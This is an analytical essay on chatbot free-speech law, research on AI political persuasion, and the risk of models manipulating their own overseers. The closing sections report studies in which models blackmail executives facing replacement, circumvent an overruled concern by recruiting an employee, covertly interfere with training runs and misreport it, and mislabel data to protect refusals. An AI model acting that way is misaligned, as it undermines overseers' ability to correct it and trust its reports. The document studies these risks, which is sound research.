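*Moody* helps the companies somewhat. The majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, and writing an answer seems more expressive than that. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it hands the judgement to an AI. In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law that restricts addictive feeds for minors. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* reports that he regarded the feeds as a mirror of what each user already likes rather than the platform's own message. Unlike a chatbot that argues for a party's policies,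 one that flatters its user into staying longer resembles a mirror in this sense.

Megan Garcia brought the case that dealt directly with chatbots. Her teenage son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. She sued Character Technologies, which made the app, along with its founders and Google, for wrongful death, negligence, product liability and unfair business practices. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. According to Courthouse News, it relied on earlier cases in which families blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons and Dragons.

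In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the main claims proceed. According to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University, she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive that output. Her ruling left open whether chatbots have free-speech protection, though some accounts say it denied them any. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, criticizes her analysis as cursory. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

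Free-speech questions keep arising in lawsuits against AI developers. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a tracker with nearly 100 liability cases against them. In one, a father alleges that Google's Gemini coached his son through violent "missions" that ended in the son's suicide. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, OpenAI has raised a free-speech defence in a lawsuit by a widow who blames ChatGPT for helping to plan a shooting at Florida State University.

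FIRE begins its argument for protecting AI output with a case about a mushroom encyclopedia. In 1988, two people needed liver transplants after picking and eating mushrooms that the book had led them to think were safe. The Ninth Circuit refused to let them sue the publisher, fearing that writers would avoid any subject on which a mistake could injure a reader. FIRE expects developers who face broad liability to make their models refuse useful questions about health or household chemicals. The argument is good when applied to information but weaker for an AI companion that adapts to a lonely teenager over months, and FIRE concedes that not everything an AI system does may raise the same First Amendment issues as the mushroom book.

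FIRE also argues that developers express themselves when they choose training data, fine-tune a model and write its instructions. If so, free speech gives more protection to manipulation that a developer intends than to manipulation that nobody chose. If a model picked up guilt-tripping by accident, for example, it would be hard for the developer to claim the guilt-tripping as its own expression.

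### Texas and the companion chatbots

Texas has a law that uses the word. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and carries civil penalties. Its section headed "Manipulation of human behavior", as the Texas Legislature enacted it, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to do one of three things:

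1. Physically harm themselves, including by suicide.
2. Harm another person.
3. Engage in criminal activity.

As introduced, the Texas bill also contained a ban on manipulation "to circumvent informed decision-making". This second ban would have forbidden AI systems to intentionally use deceptive trade practices as Texas consumer law defines them. It was the part of the bill closest to European law, and the enacted version omits it.

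The surviving section is fairly safe in court because it covers so little. It does not concern politics or public debate, it does not require companies to publish opinions, and the harms it lists are ones that states have long tried to prevent. The intent requirement protects developers whose models produce harmful output by accident. It also makes the ban resemble a ban on incitement, which the First Amendment does not protect. But "encourage" covers more than incitement, and the law does not require the harm to be imminent. A novelist's chatbot character who praises a bank robber might be a hard case.

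Because the Texas law requires intent, it does not cover most of the manipulation people worry about. A company that trains a companion chatbot to keep users talking, and finds that it sometimes encourages despair, has not intended to cause self-harm. The facts alleged in Garcia's lawsuit would probably not violate the Texas law unless she could show that the company wanted that result. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act does not require such intent. The intent requirement also means that Texas restricts companies where their constitutional argument is best, because a developer's free-speech claim is strongest for what it chose to express. The law would survive a constitutional challenge only if the harms are grave enough to overcome that argument.

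In October 2025, while lawsuits like Garcia's were in the courts, California took a product-based approach when Newsom signed SB 243 on companion chatbots. The law requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to take steps to limit sexually explicit content shown to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. These duties apply to a known type of product and address injuries that a court can identify, without regulating political views, so California can defend them with evidence it lacked for AB 2839.

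A newer California law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", comes much closer to regulating manipulation itself. Its main duties start on 1 July 2027, according to FIRE's *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem*. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from doing any of the following with minors:

- claiming to be human
- encouraging them to hide their use of the chatbot
- discouraging them from telling appropriate people about health or safety concerns
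- claiming a "special or unique understanding" of them based on a supposed relationship
- praising or flattering them excessively for the context

A philosopher who defines manipulation as trickery or pressure would say that most of this list qualifies. The law also requires the chatbot's memory to be off by default and limits minors to two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings.

FIRE objects that nobody can say how much praise is excessive. It also compares the rules to California's ban on selling violent video games to children, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2011. FIRE's case is strongest against the rules on flattery, which people may legally offer a child in person or in print. It is weaker against the rules on chatbots claiming to be human, because that claim is false and a judge could easily check it. Courts may well treat these rules differently. FIRE also points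 out that operators must either rely on a signal of the user's age or apply the restrictions to everyone, so adults could lose lawful conversations too.

Attorneys general are also testing lawsuits, which need no new statute. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive over ChatGPT. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the suit to give other plaintiffs a model to follow and to show legislators which chatbot problems they might ban. Lawsuits meet the First Amendment's demand for concrete harm fairly well because they start with an injured person, but they work poorly against manipulation that influences millions of people slightly and leaves nobody with a provable injury.

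### Does free speech explain SB 53's silence?

The case for this explanation rests on two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024. If SB 53 had listed manipulation, a large developer would have had to publish a framework stating when persuasion becomes catastrophic. For political persuasion, the developer would have to decide which changes of opinion count as distortion, and a judge might well see this as the sort of contested opinion that Smith held a state cannot easily compel. The court would then probably apply strict scrutiny, and the state would have to prove that no less intrusive measure would work. The timing also fits, since Mendez ruled against AB 2839 on 29 August 2025, about two weeks before the Senate approved SB 53.

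However, the omission is older than those decisions. The Legislature had already passed SB 1047, which didn't mention manipulation, when the Ninth Circuit ruled for X on 4 September 2024. Until then, the only ruling on AB 587 had gone in California's favour, so the SB 1047 list can't have been a response to that defeat. SB 53's drafters could have had the later rulings in mind, but they were mostly trimming an existing list.

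California's legislators have also repeatedly risked free-speech challenges when they cared about a problem. They passed both election deepfake laws within weeks of SB 1047, and later limited how much a chatbot may flatter a child. Wiener may have been more cautious than his colleagues after SB 1047 was vetoed.

SB 53 itself compels speech, and the frameworks and risk summaries it requires are not advertisements, just as AB 587's reports were not. A company could try to use *X Corp.* against those requirements, but it would have a harder time, because whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent is a technical question and few people defend making one. Still, the drafters accepted some constitutional risk to cover the dangers they chose to list.

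Careful drafting could also have reduced the legal risk of including manipulation. A bill could require companies to report only the results of persuasion trials, or cover only deception about how to vote. California courts normally keep the valid parts of a law that contains a severability clause, which tells them to do so, so striking down a persuasion duty would not necessarily have invalidated the rest of SB 53.

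Adding manipulation to SB 53's list would have achieved little, because the law's harm thresholds and single-incident test would still exclude most election manipulation campaigns, as well as a companion app that harmed its users one at a time. To cover them, the Legislature would have had to change what counts as a catastrophe. So although free speech is a good reason to word a manipulation duty carefully, it explains little of why SB 53 omits manipulation.

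## Evidence on how well AI persuades people

Whether manipulation belongs on a list of catastrophic risks depends partly on how much a conversation with a model can change people's views, and on whether more capable models change them more. Most academic trials of this resemble Google DeepMind's studies of Gemini, in which participants rate their agreement with a statement before and after a conversation. A control group skips the persuasion or chats about something harmless. The effect is the difference between the groups' average ratings afterwards, in percentage points. An effect of 10 points means that average agreement is 10 points higher than in the control group, not that one person in ten changed sides.

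### Policies and candidates

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from UK adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which they believe is the largest study of the subject. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Participants discussed 707 political issues with 19 models, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. Opinions moved by 8.3 points when the researchers simply told the models to be as persuasive as they could, and by 10.6 points when the instruction was to focus on facts and evidence.

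Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in the United States, so the question is not settled. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the recent studies their result contradicts were smaller.

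People usually hold firmer views about candidates than about farm subsidies or planning rules. Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could change people's views of candidates before three national elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in *Nature*, describes how more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 2 to 3 points, and the model shifted its candidate's opponents more than its supporters. In Massachusetts, where the model discussed a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits.

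The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Senior author David Rand said that roughly one in ten respondents switched when asked how they would vote that day. They stated that intention minutes after the conversation, and none of these trials checked how anyone actually voted. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), whereas targets of a covert campaign would not.

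### Against human persuaders

Catastrophic risk lists are mostly concerned with what a model adds to what people can already do, so how it compares with human persuaders matters more than how persuasive it is by itself. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 participants debate either another person or GPT-4 in short timed rounds. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Without this information, GPT-4 did about as well as a human. With it, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a human who lacked it.

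The original article also reported that GPT-4 with personal information beat GPT-4 without it. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error. The estimate still favours personalisation, but the sample was too small to rule out no effect.

A year later the comparison was no longer close. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, British participants discussed one of ten policies by text with either a model or a human persuader, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers tried hard to help the human persuaders, offering prizes of up to £1,000 and letting the debaters choose the issues.

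| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | About three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About eight hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
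| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a tool built around the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models moved opinion by about 13 points. After talking to a model, 48% of the people who had opposed the policy supported it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. No human persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average. Coaching let the debaters read what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. It made them write more and cite more facts, but the gain in persuasiveness was small and could have been due to chance.

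In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from Appco, a British firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, persuaded people to give about 7p more than a control group did, and Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded people to give about 21p more. This result is notable because Google DeepMind's studies of Gemini had found a weaker effect on behaviour than on opinion, but people give money away easily when the amount is small and they received it minutes earlier.

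The format of the contest suited the AI. The human persuaders had to type, could not paste in prepared answers and did not know the people they were persuading. A canvasser who does well in person may be much less persuasive when typing. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that friends, salespeople or politicians might do better, and that speech and face-to-face meetings may favour human persuaders, although they cite recent studies that found only a small advantage for video over text.

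### Why models persuade

The AI's lead over people is most likely due to its writing more, and faster. In the 2026 trials, the coached debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

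This does not prove that the claims themselves persuade people. A long list of arguments may contain the one that a particular person finds convincing, or people may take length as a sign of a strong case. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart.

The 2025 experiments had produced similar results. The skills people tend to associate with a gifted manipulator were not the most effective. Storytelling did less well than facts, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing experiences, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

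#### Training and size

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared models of very different sizes. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training raised persuasion by about 1.6 points. But the relationship was not reliable among commercial models, whose developers had each done their own post-training, the refinement that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released eight months apart, differed by 3.5 points. The newer one was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger.

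Post-training can also target persuasion directly. The researchers trained a second model to predict how far each possible reply would shift someone's view. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to shift it most. This method raised the persuasive effect of a small open model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate persuasive conversations brought no significant gain.

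These results weaken the EU Code's case for treating manipulation as a risk specific to the most advanced models, and they suggest that testing only the largest models will miss some of the risk. But over a longer period, more capable models do seem to be more persuasive. GPT-4 matched ordinary people in debate, while models from 2025 and 2026 beat champions. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that two Claude models from 2024 and early 2025 were no more persuasive than campaign videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven newer models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The studies used different prompts and issues, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning to write better prompts.

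#### Personal information

The Code lists personalised targeting as a means of manipulation, and it is probably the best-known fear about AI propaganda. The evidence that it makes messages more persuasive is thin. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, an early set of experiments, found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological traits could influence their attitudes. But Argyle and colleagues found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving the model a participant's views and background increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalising increased it by more than one point.

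The researchers supplied fairly basic facts, such as age, ideology and a short written explanation of the person's opinion. An assistant that has talked to someone every day for a year has far more information, and these trials cannot show how persuasive it could be with it.

#### Persuasion and accuracy

The methods that made models more persuasive in 2025 also tended to make them less truthful. A fact-checking model whose assessments agreed well with those of professionals rated 81% of the claims accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, it rated 78% accurate under most instructions and 62% when the researchers told the chatbot to fill its argument with information. They estimated that a chatbot with every persuasive advantage they studied would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

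The false claims were probably a by-product of pushing models to produce many facts, because they seem to run out of accurate ones. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

In the 2026 trials, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no connection with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. This is the closest the persuasion trials come to measuring manipulation. A model that makes claims faster than someone can weigh them, many of them wrong, misrepresents information in a way that makes her decision worse, even if every sentence looks like rational argument.

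Vargiu and Nai report that in all three countries Lin and colleagues studied, models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates, despite instructions to stick to the facts.

### How long it lasts

A month after the 2025 conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained. About a third of the effect on American voters also remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found that just over half remained after five weeks on their main measure.

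The longest follow-up found much smaller effects. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues collected new ratings from 2,782 of their participants who had discussed policies, most of them about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Among the people who had been asked to donate, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

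The 1.9 points that remained after ten months are some evidence that participants weren't just trying to please the researchers, since they would have had little reason to keep that up for so long. But an AI that talks to each voter once, in the spring, will have lost most of its influence by an autumn election, while one that talks to them in the last week will have lost very little.

### Getting people to listen

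In all these trials, researchers paid people to have the conversation. Aggarwal et al. (2023), writing about advertising, list reasons survey experiments may exaggerate persuasive effects: participants are more attentive than they would be at home, some give the answers they think the researchers want, and nobody measures how quickly the effect fades. The newer chatbot trials handle the last two problems reasonably well. Attention remains a serious problem because the most persuasive conversations are long and full of facts, and few people would choose to have one.

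Chen and colleagues are among the few who have measured this. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat with a bot about politics, and got 55 conversations. Including about five cents to run the model, each conversation cost $3.68. Their experiments had shown a shift of about 5 points in support for a policy after five weeks, so they estimated that one conversation in twenty produced a lasting convert, at $74 per convert. Offering people a dollar to chat lowered this to $53, and recruiting them from a paid survey site lowered it to $48. They estimated that persuading a voter with ordinary video advertisements costs $100.

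The chatbot's cost advantage depends almost entirely on how much of the advertisements' effect in a survey experiment is assumed to carry over to real life, where people ignore most advertisements. Chen and colleagues asked twelve experts to estimate this share and used the lowest answer, 1%, although the median was 14%. At 14%, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and at 2% they would be about as cheap as the chatbot. Chen and colleagues did not discount the chatbot's own effect. Somebody who chooses to start a conversation is probably more attentive than somebody waiting for a video to end, so the chatbot's effect should be discounted less, but still discounted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions, and they found that people who came through Meta were less engaged or persuadable than their survey participants. It is therefore unknown whether the chatbot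 is cheaper.

The figures on scale are more robust. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the bot. If the same advertisement reached 130 million American adults, it would win over about 57,000 of them. Newer models may persuade more of the people who talk to them, but better arguments won't reach people who ignore the advertisement.

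Voters in a real campaign also hear from the other side, and they may distrust the messenger. Telling people they are talking to an AI does not seem to help them resist. Chen and colleagues found no difference in persuasiveness between a bot that admitted it was a bot and one that claimed to be human. Suspicion of the AI's motives may matter more, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people are harder to persuade when they see the model as partisan.

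### What it would take to change a national result

To see how these limits combine, suppose a campaign's chatbot shifts the people it talks to by 3 points, roughly the American result. If it reaches 5% of voters and half the effect lasts until polling day, the electorate as a whole moves by 3 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.075 points.

Crudely assuming that a point on the preference scale is worth about a point of vote share, 7,500 people in an electorate of 10 million would switch candidates. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap between them would change by 15,000 votes, or 0.15 points. That would change the result only in an extremely close election. Overturning a 2-point lead would require more than 100,000 people to switch, over thirteen times as many.

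| Case | Shift (points) | Voters reached | Share that lasts | Electorate moves by (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 5% | Half | 0.075 |
| Take-up of the Meta advertisement in Chen and colleagues | 3 | 0.9% | Half | 0.013 |
| Whole effect lasts | 3 | 5% | All | 0.15 |
| Strongest chatbot estimated by Hackenburg and colleagues | 15.9 | 5% | Half | 0.40 |
| Canadian and Polish effect, wide reach | 10 | 20% | Half | 1.0 |
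| Starting effect, very wide reach | 3 | 67% | Half | 1.0 |

Making the effect permanent only doubles the result. Even the most persuasive AI in the 2025 research falls well short if it talks to one voter in twenty. A campaign would have to reach more people, and it will find it very hard to get a fifth of the country to talk to its bot.

Low take-up also limits AI persuasion in smaller elections. *Tailored Truths* (2025) suggests that small groups could afford to influence local races with cheap AI persuasion, and mentions a turnout of about 15% in council elections. At that turnout, 15,000 people would vote in a town with 100,000 eligible voters. Moving the result by one point would mean changing 150 votes, which at a 5-point effect would take 3,000 conversations with people who will turn out. At $74 per vote this would cost about $11,000, which a determined local group could raise. But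 at the take-up Chen and colleagues measured, only about 130 of the 15,000 voters would talk to the bot, and it would change about seven votes.

The company that makes a popular chatbot does not have this problem, because people already use its product. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose assistants every week, some of them about politics. If slanted answers reached 40% of the electorate and moved those users by one point, and half of that effect lasted, opinion across the electorate would shift by 0.2 points. This is more than the campaign's bot managed with a stronger argument, and the company would pay nothing to recruit anyone. Weekly use might also sustain an effect that would otherwise fade, though Hackenburg and colleagues leave that to future research. They point out that developers could tilt a contest just by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

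If two opposing campaigns use equally good bots, their effects largely cancel out, so the calculation should use only the difference between them. But people will campaign against an assistant's slant only if they notice it.

### What is known from real elections

Research on political advertising gives some idea of what to expect from AI. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point. Hewitt et al. (2024) note that small effects per person can still matter in a competitive election, given enough advertising. The same would be true of a chatbot, but only if it had the reach that advertisers buy, which chatbots so far lack.

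Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) write that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Their sources include a company's case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election and Anthropic's September 2026 report on the misuse of its models. They also cite evidence that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums. This is evidence that people are trying the technology, but not that it has changed votes. The company behind the case study also sells campaign bots, so it has an interest in saying that they work.

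Influence operations also have trouble reaching people. Fake accounts can post any amount of AI-written text, but people have to read it, and reading a post persuades them less than a conversation does. Hackenburg and colleagues expect differences in how many people see a message to matter more than differences in how persuasive it is. Running the accounts also still seems hard, since Mythos Preview could not manage a network of fake personas by itself in Anthropic's test.

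A field experiment could answer more of these questions than another survey. A campaign could offer its bot to a random half of its contacts, leave the other half alone, and ask both groups about the election weeks later without mentioning the bot. The comparison would have to include everyone who was offered the bot, including the great majority who ignored it. None of the chatbot trials described here did that.

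## Manipulation of developers and overseers as a route to loss of control

Mass persuasion is limited by the difficulty of reaching enough people and by effects that fade, but these problems matter much less when a model influences its own supervisors. A campaign that uses a chatbot to swing an election must first get a large share of the country to talk to it. Supervisors are already paid to read what the model writes, there may be only one or two of them, and the effect has to last only until they approve something they shouldn't have.

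### From a changed mind to a lost safeguard

The argument that this is a catastrophic risk has four steps:

1. Human control of a model depends on decisions that people make. Somebody reads the test results, approves the release, grants access to a computer system or answers an alarm by shutting the model down.
2. These people rely on evidence, and some of it comes from the model itself, which may write the status reports and explain its own mistakes.
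3. A model that can change their judgement can therefore get a different decision without breaking through any technical barrier.
4. If it can do this whenever a decision matters, people still have the off switch but can no longer count on using it.

The last step is what the EU Code calls loss of control, and it does not require persuading voters. The harm comes from whatever the model does once nobody can correct it.

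Oversight depends on human judgement, but it is uncertain whether a model could sway a wary expert, and whether it would try. The persuasion trials do not settle whether it could, because their participants were mostly discussing public policies in which they had no professional stake. An engineer can check a model's claims against the logs, but unlike the trial participants, she may have come to trust the model after working with it for months. A company could test a model's ability to sway reviewers by giving two groups the same flawed safety file, letting only one group question the model, and comparing how many in each group approve the release.

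### The AI-box experiments

In 2002, some people thought that a dangerous AI would be harmless on sealed hardware with only a text channel to its programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, replied that it would persuade someone to let it out. When people told him that nothing could persuade them, he offered to play the AI in a private text chat lasting at least two hours. The other player, the gatekeeper, could refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none, and would win $10 in the March 2002 game or $20 in the July game for holding out.

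Yudkowsky won both games. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he describes three more, which he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, having won three of the five games overall.

The early games give some reason to doubt willpower as a safeguard. The gatekeepers had said they could not imagine an argument that would move them, and then a human playing the AI got them to let it out in one conversation. But the games show little about how often this would happen or why. Neither player may reveal what was said, so outsiders cannot tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to a good argument or, say, wanted to make other people take the danger seriously. Letting out an imaginary AI also had almost no consequences. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

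The rules Yudkowsky wrote after the second game also favour the AI. One gatekeeper has sole power to release it, must keep talking and may not consult friends. If the gatekeeper tests the AI, the AI player makes up the result. In the discussion of *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, a forum post by a player who lost, one commenter says he would tell a real AI that he wanted to think about it overnight and ask other smart people. Companies can make this a rule by requiring two people to approve a risky step and letting them check the evidence separately. Yudkowsky suggested games with a committee of gatekeepers but left it to others to try them.

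### The same risk under other names

The EU Code (Samwald and colleagues) lists deception as one possible origin of loss of control, along with resistance to goal modification and power-seeking. Its definition of deception explicitly includes undermining oversight. Persuasion is missing from that entry, but it appears in the Code's general list of risk sources, as does the ability "to evade human oversight". A company's analysis of loss of control should therefore consider whether its model could persuade staff to let it evade their oversight. The glossary also includes AI models among possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

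Misleading the person who approves a release could also count as harmful manipulation, since she is plausibly one of the Code's "high-stakes decision-makers". A company's choice of heading matters because its framework may have tiers for only one of the two risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has tiers for loss of control but none for manipulation.

Two of OpenAI's Research Categories cover this route. "Undermining Safeguards" is a model's ability and tendency to act against its safeguards, for example by deceiving people, colluding with the models that monitor it or planting weaknesses in safety code. "Long-range Autonomy" is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed".

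Both categories have consequences once a model reaches High or Critical in a Tracked Category. The company must then show that its safeguards hold up against any ability or tendency it has found in the model to undermine them. It must also write a report on safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm on its own initiative. OpenAI has designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, which meets that condition.

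In such a report, OpenAI may claim that "AI and human oversight" detects and stops harmful actions. That claim is only as reliable as the humans' judgement. OpenAI also warns that a model able to bypass technical safeguards, such as monitoring, could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. A model that could persuade staff to turn off the monitoring would have the same effect. In 2023, OpenAI proposed measuring how persuasive a model is with its staff, but none of its categories requires this.

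### When what the model tells people is true

These provisions mostly depend on deception, so they may not cover a model that manipulates its overseers without lying. Suppose a model is trying to keep its access to a company's servers. When asked for a safety summary, it reports the nine tests that went well and leaves out the tenth.

The Code's definition of deception can cover misleading omissions. It is based on the false beliefs a model systematically produces, and a reviewer can form a false belief from true statements. A model that misled a reviewer only once, at a critical moment, might not meet the definition because of the word "systematically". The omission might still count as harmful manipulation, which does not require a lie.

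The gap is wider when the model changes what someone thinks is right without giving them a false belief. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic. The model found evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. It raised the problem internally, and leadership reviewed the concern and told the model to drop it. After the company published the result, the model tried to alert outsiders, but the system blocked it. It then gave a hesitant junior employee evidence and encouragement until she raised the question with researchers at other companies.

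The model warned the employee about the risk to her job and told her that it would not ask her to sacrifice her career, so she was not obviously deceived. But the model used her to get around both the simulated company's decision and its technical block. A test that counts false statements would miss this pattern, and Lynch and colleagues say they have no reliable automated way to score it, because it consists of "individually reasonable disclosures" and emotional framing.

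Many readers will side with the model because its concern was legitimate, which is a good reason not to close the gap by banning all persuasion of overseers. Developers need models that object when something is wrong, and a model that openly gives its whole case leaves the decision with the people responsible. A better rule would limit what the model does after those people reject its case. It could keep declining to help with the work, but it should not look for an employee who is easier to persuade.

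### Blackmail in simulation

The best-known evidence on whether models would act against their overseers is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models from several developers. Each model played an assistant with access to a fictional company's email, and learned that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. In the main version, its instructions gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. In another, it had no assigned goal and its replacement would have the same priorities. The table shows how many of 100 runs ended in blackmail.

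| Model | Replacement and conflicting goal | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
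| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. When they told Claude Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate in the main version fell from 96% to 37%, which is still high given the direct instruction.

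Blackmail is closer to coercion than to manipulation, so the study is evidence that models will sometimes act against the people in charge of them, but not that they are good at changing anyone's judgement. The executive was fictional, and nobody tested whether a real one would have given in.

### Later models and a real case

According to Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was 0%, but it rose to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, so part of the improvement may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

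Lynch and colleagues looked for other failures in newer models and found one that bears directly on oversight. In their simulation, a model was in charge of a training run it had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 trials and hid what it had done in 11 of those 19. In one, it reported a routine success and admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions. Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly, in one of 20 trials. Several others interfered in more than one trial but told the team.

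Models used as overseers can also mislead the people who rely on them. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether another model had followed its instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds in every transcript, so the correct label was always non-compliant. When told that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. When the researchers reversed the consequence, the rate was 17%. GPT-5.5 was wrong 11% of the time in the first condition, but the comparison between companies is unfair because the researchers had picked subjects that Claude models tend to care about. Clearer instructions cut Mythos Preview's errors to 7%, mostly because it declined to give a label.

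At least one autonomous agent has tried to pressure a real gatekeeper. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives models broad permissions on a user's behalf, and submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After the volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him, which Lynch and colleagues describe as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision. He was not the agent's developer, so SB 53's reporting rule on models that deceive their developers would not apply. But deciding whether to accept the agent's code was a form of oversight.

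### Are the scenarios too contrived?

Anthropic accepts much of this objection. The researchers repeatedly revised the scenario to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and they removed the ethical alternatives. They also placed the affair and the shutdown close together in the text the models read, which may have led the models to connect the two. At the time, the researchers knew of no such behaviour in real deployments.

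The study supports the claim that the safety training of the time did not reliably prevent blackmail when the pressure was high enough. Models from other companies behaved the same way, although the scenario had been tuned to Claude. It would be a mistake to set a risk tier by the 96% figure, because it does not estimate how often a deployed assistant would blackmail its manager.

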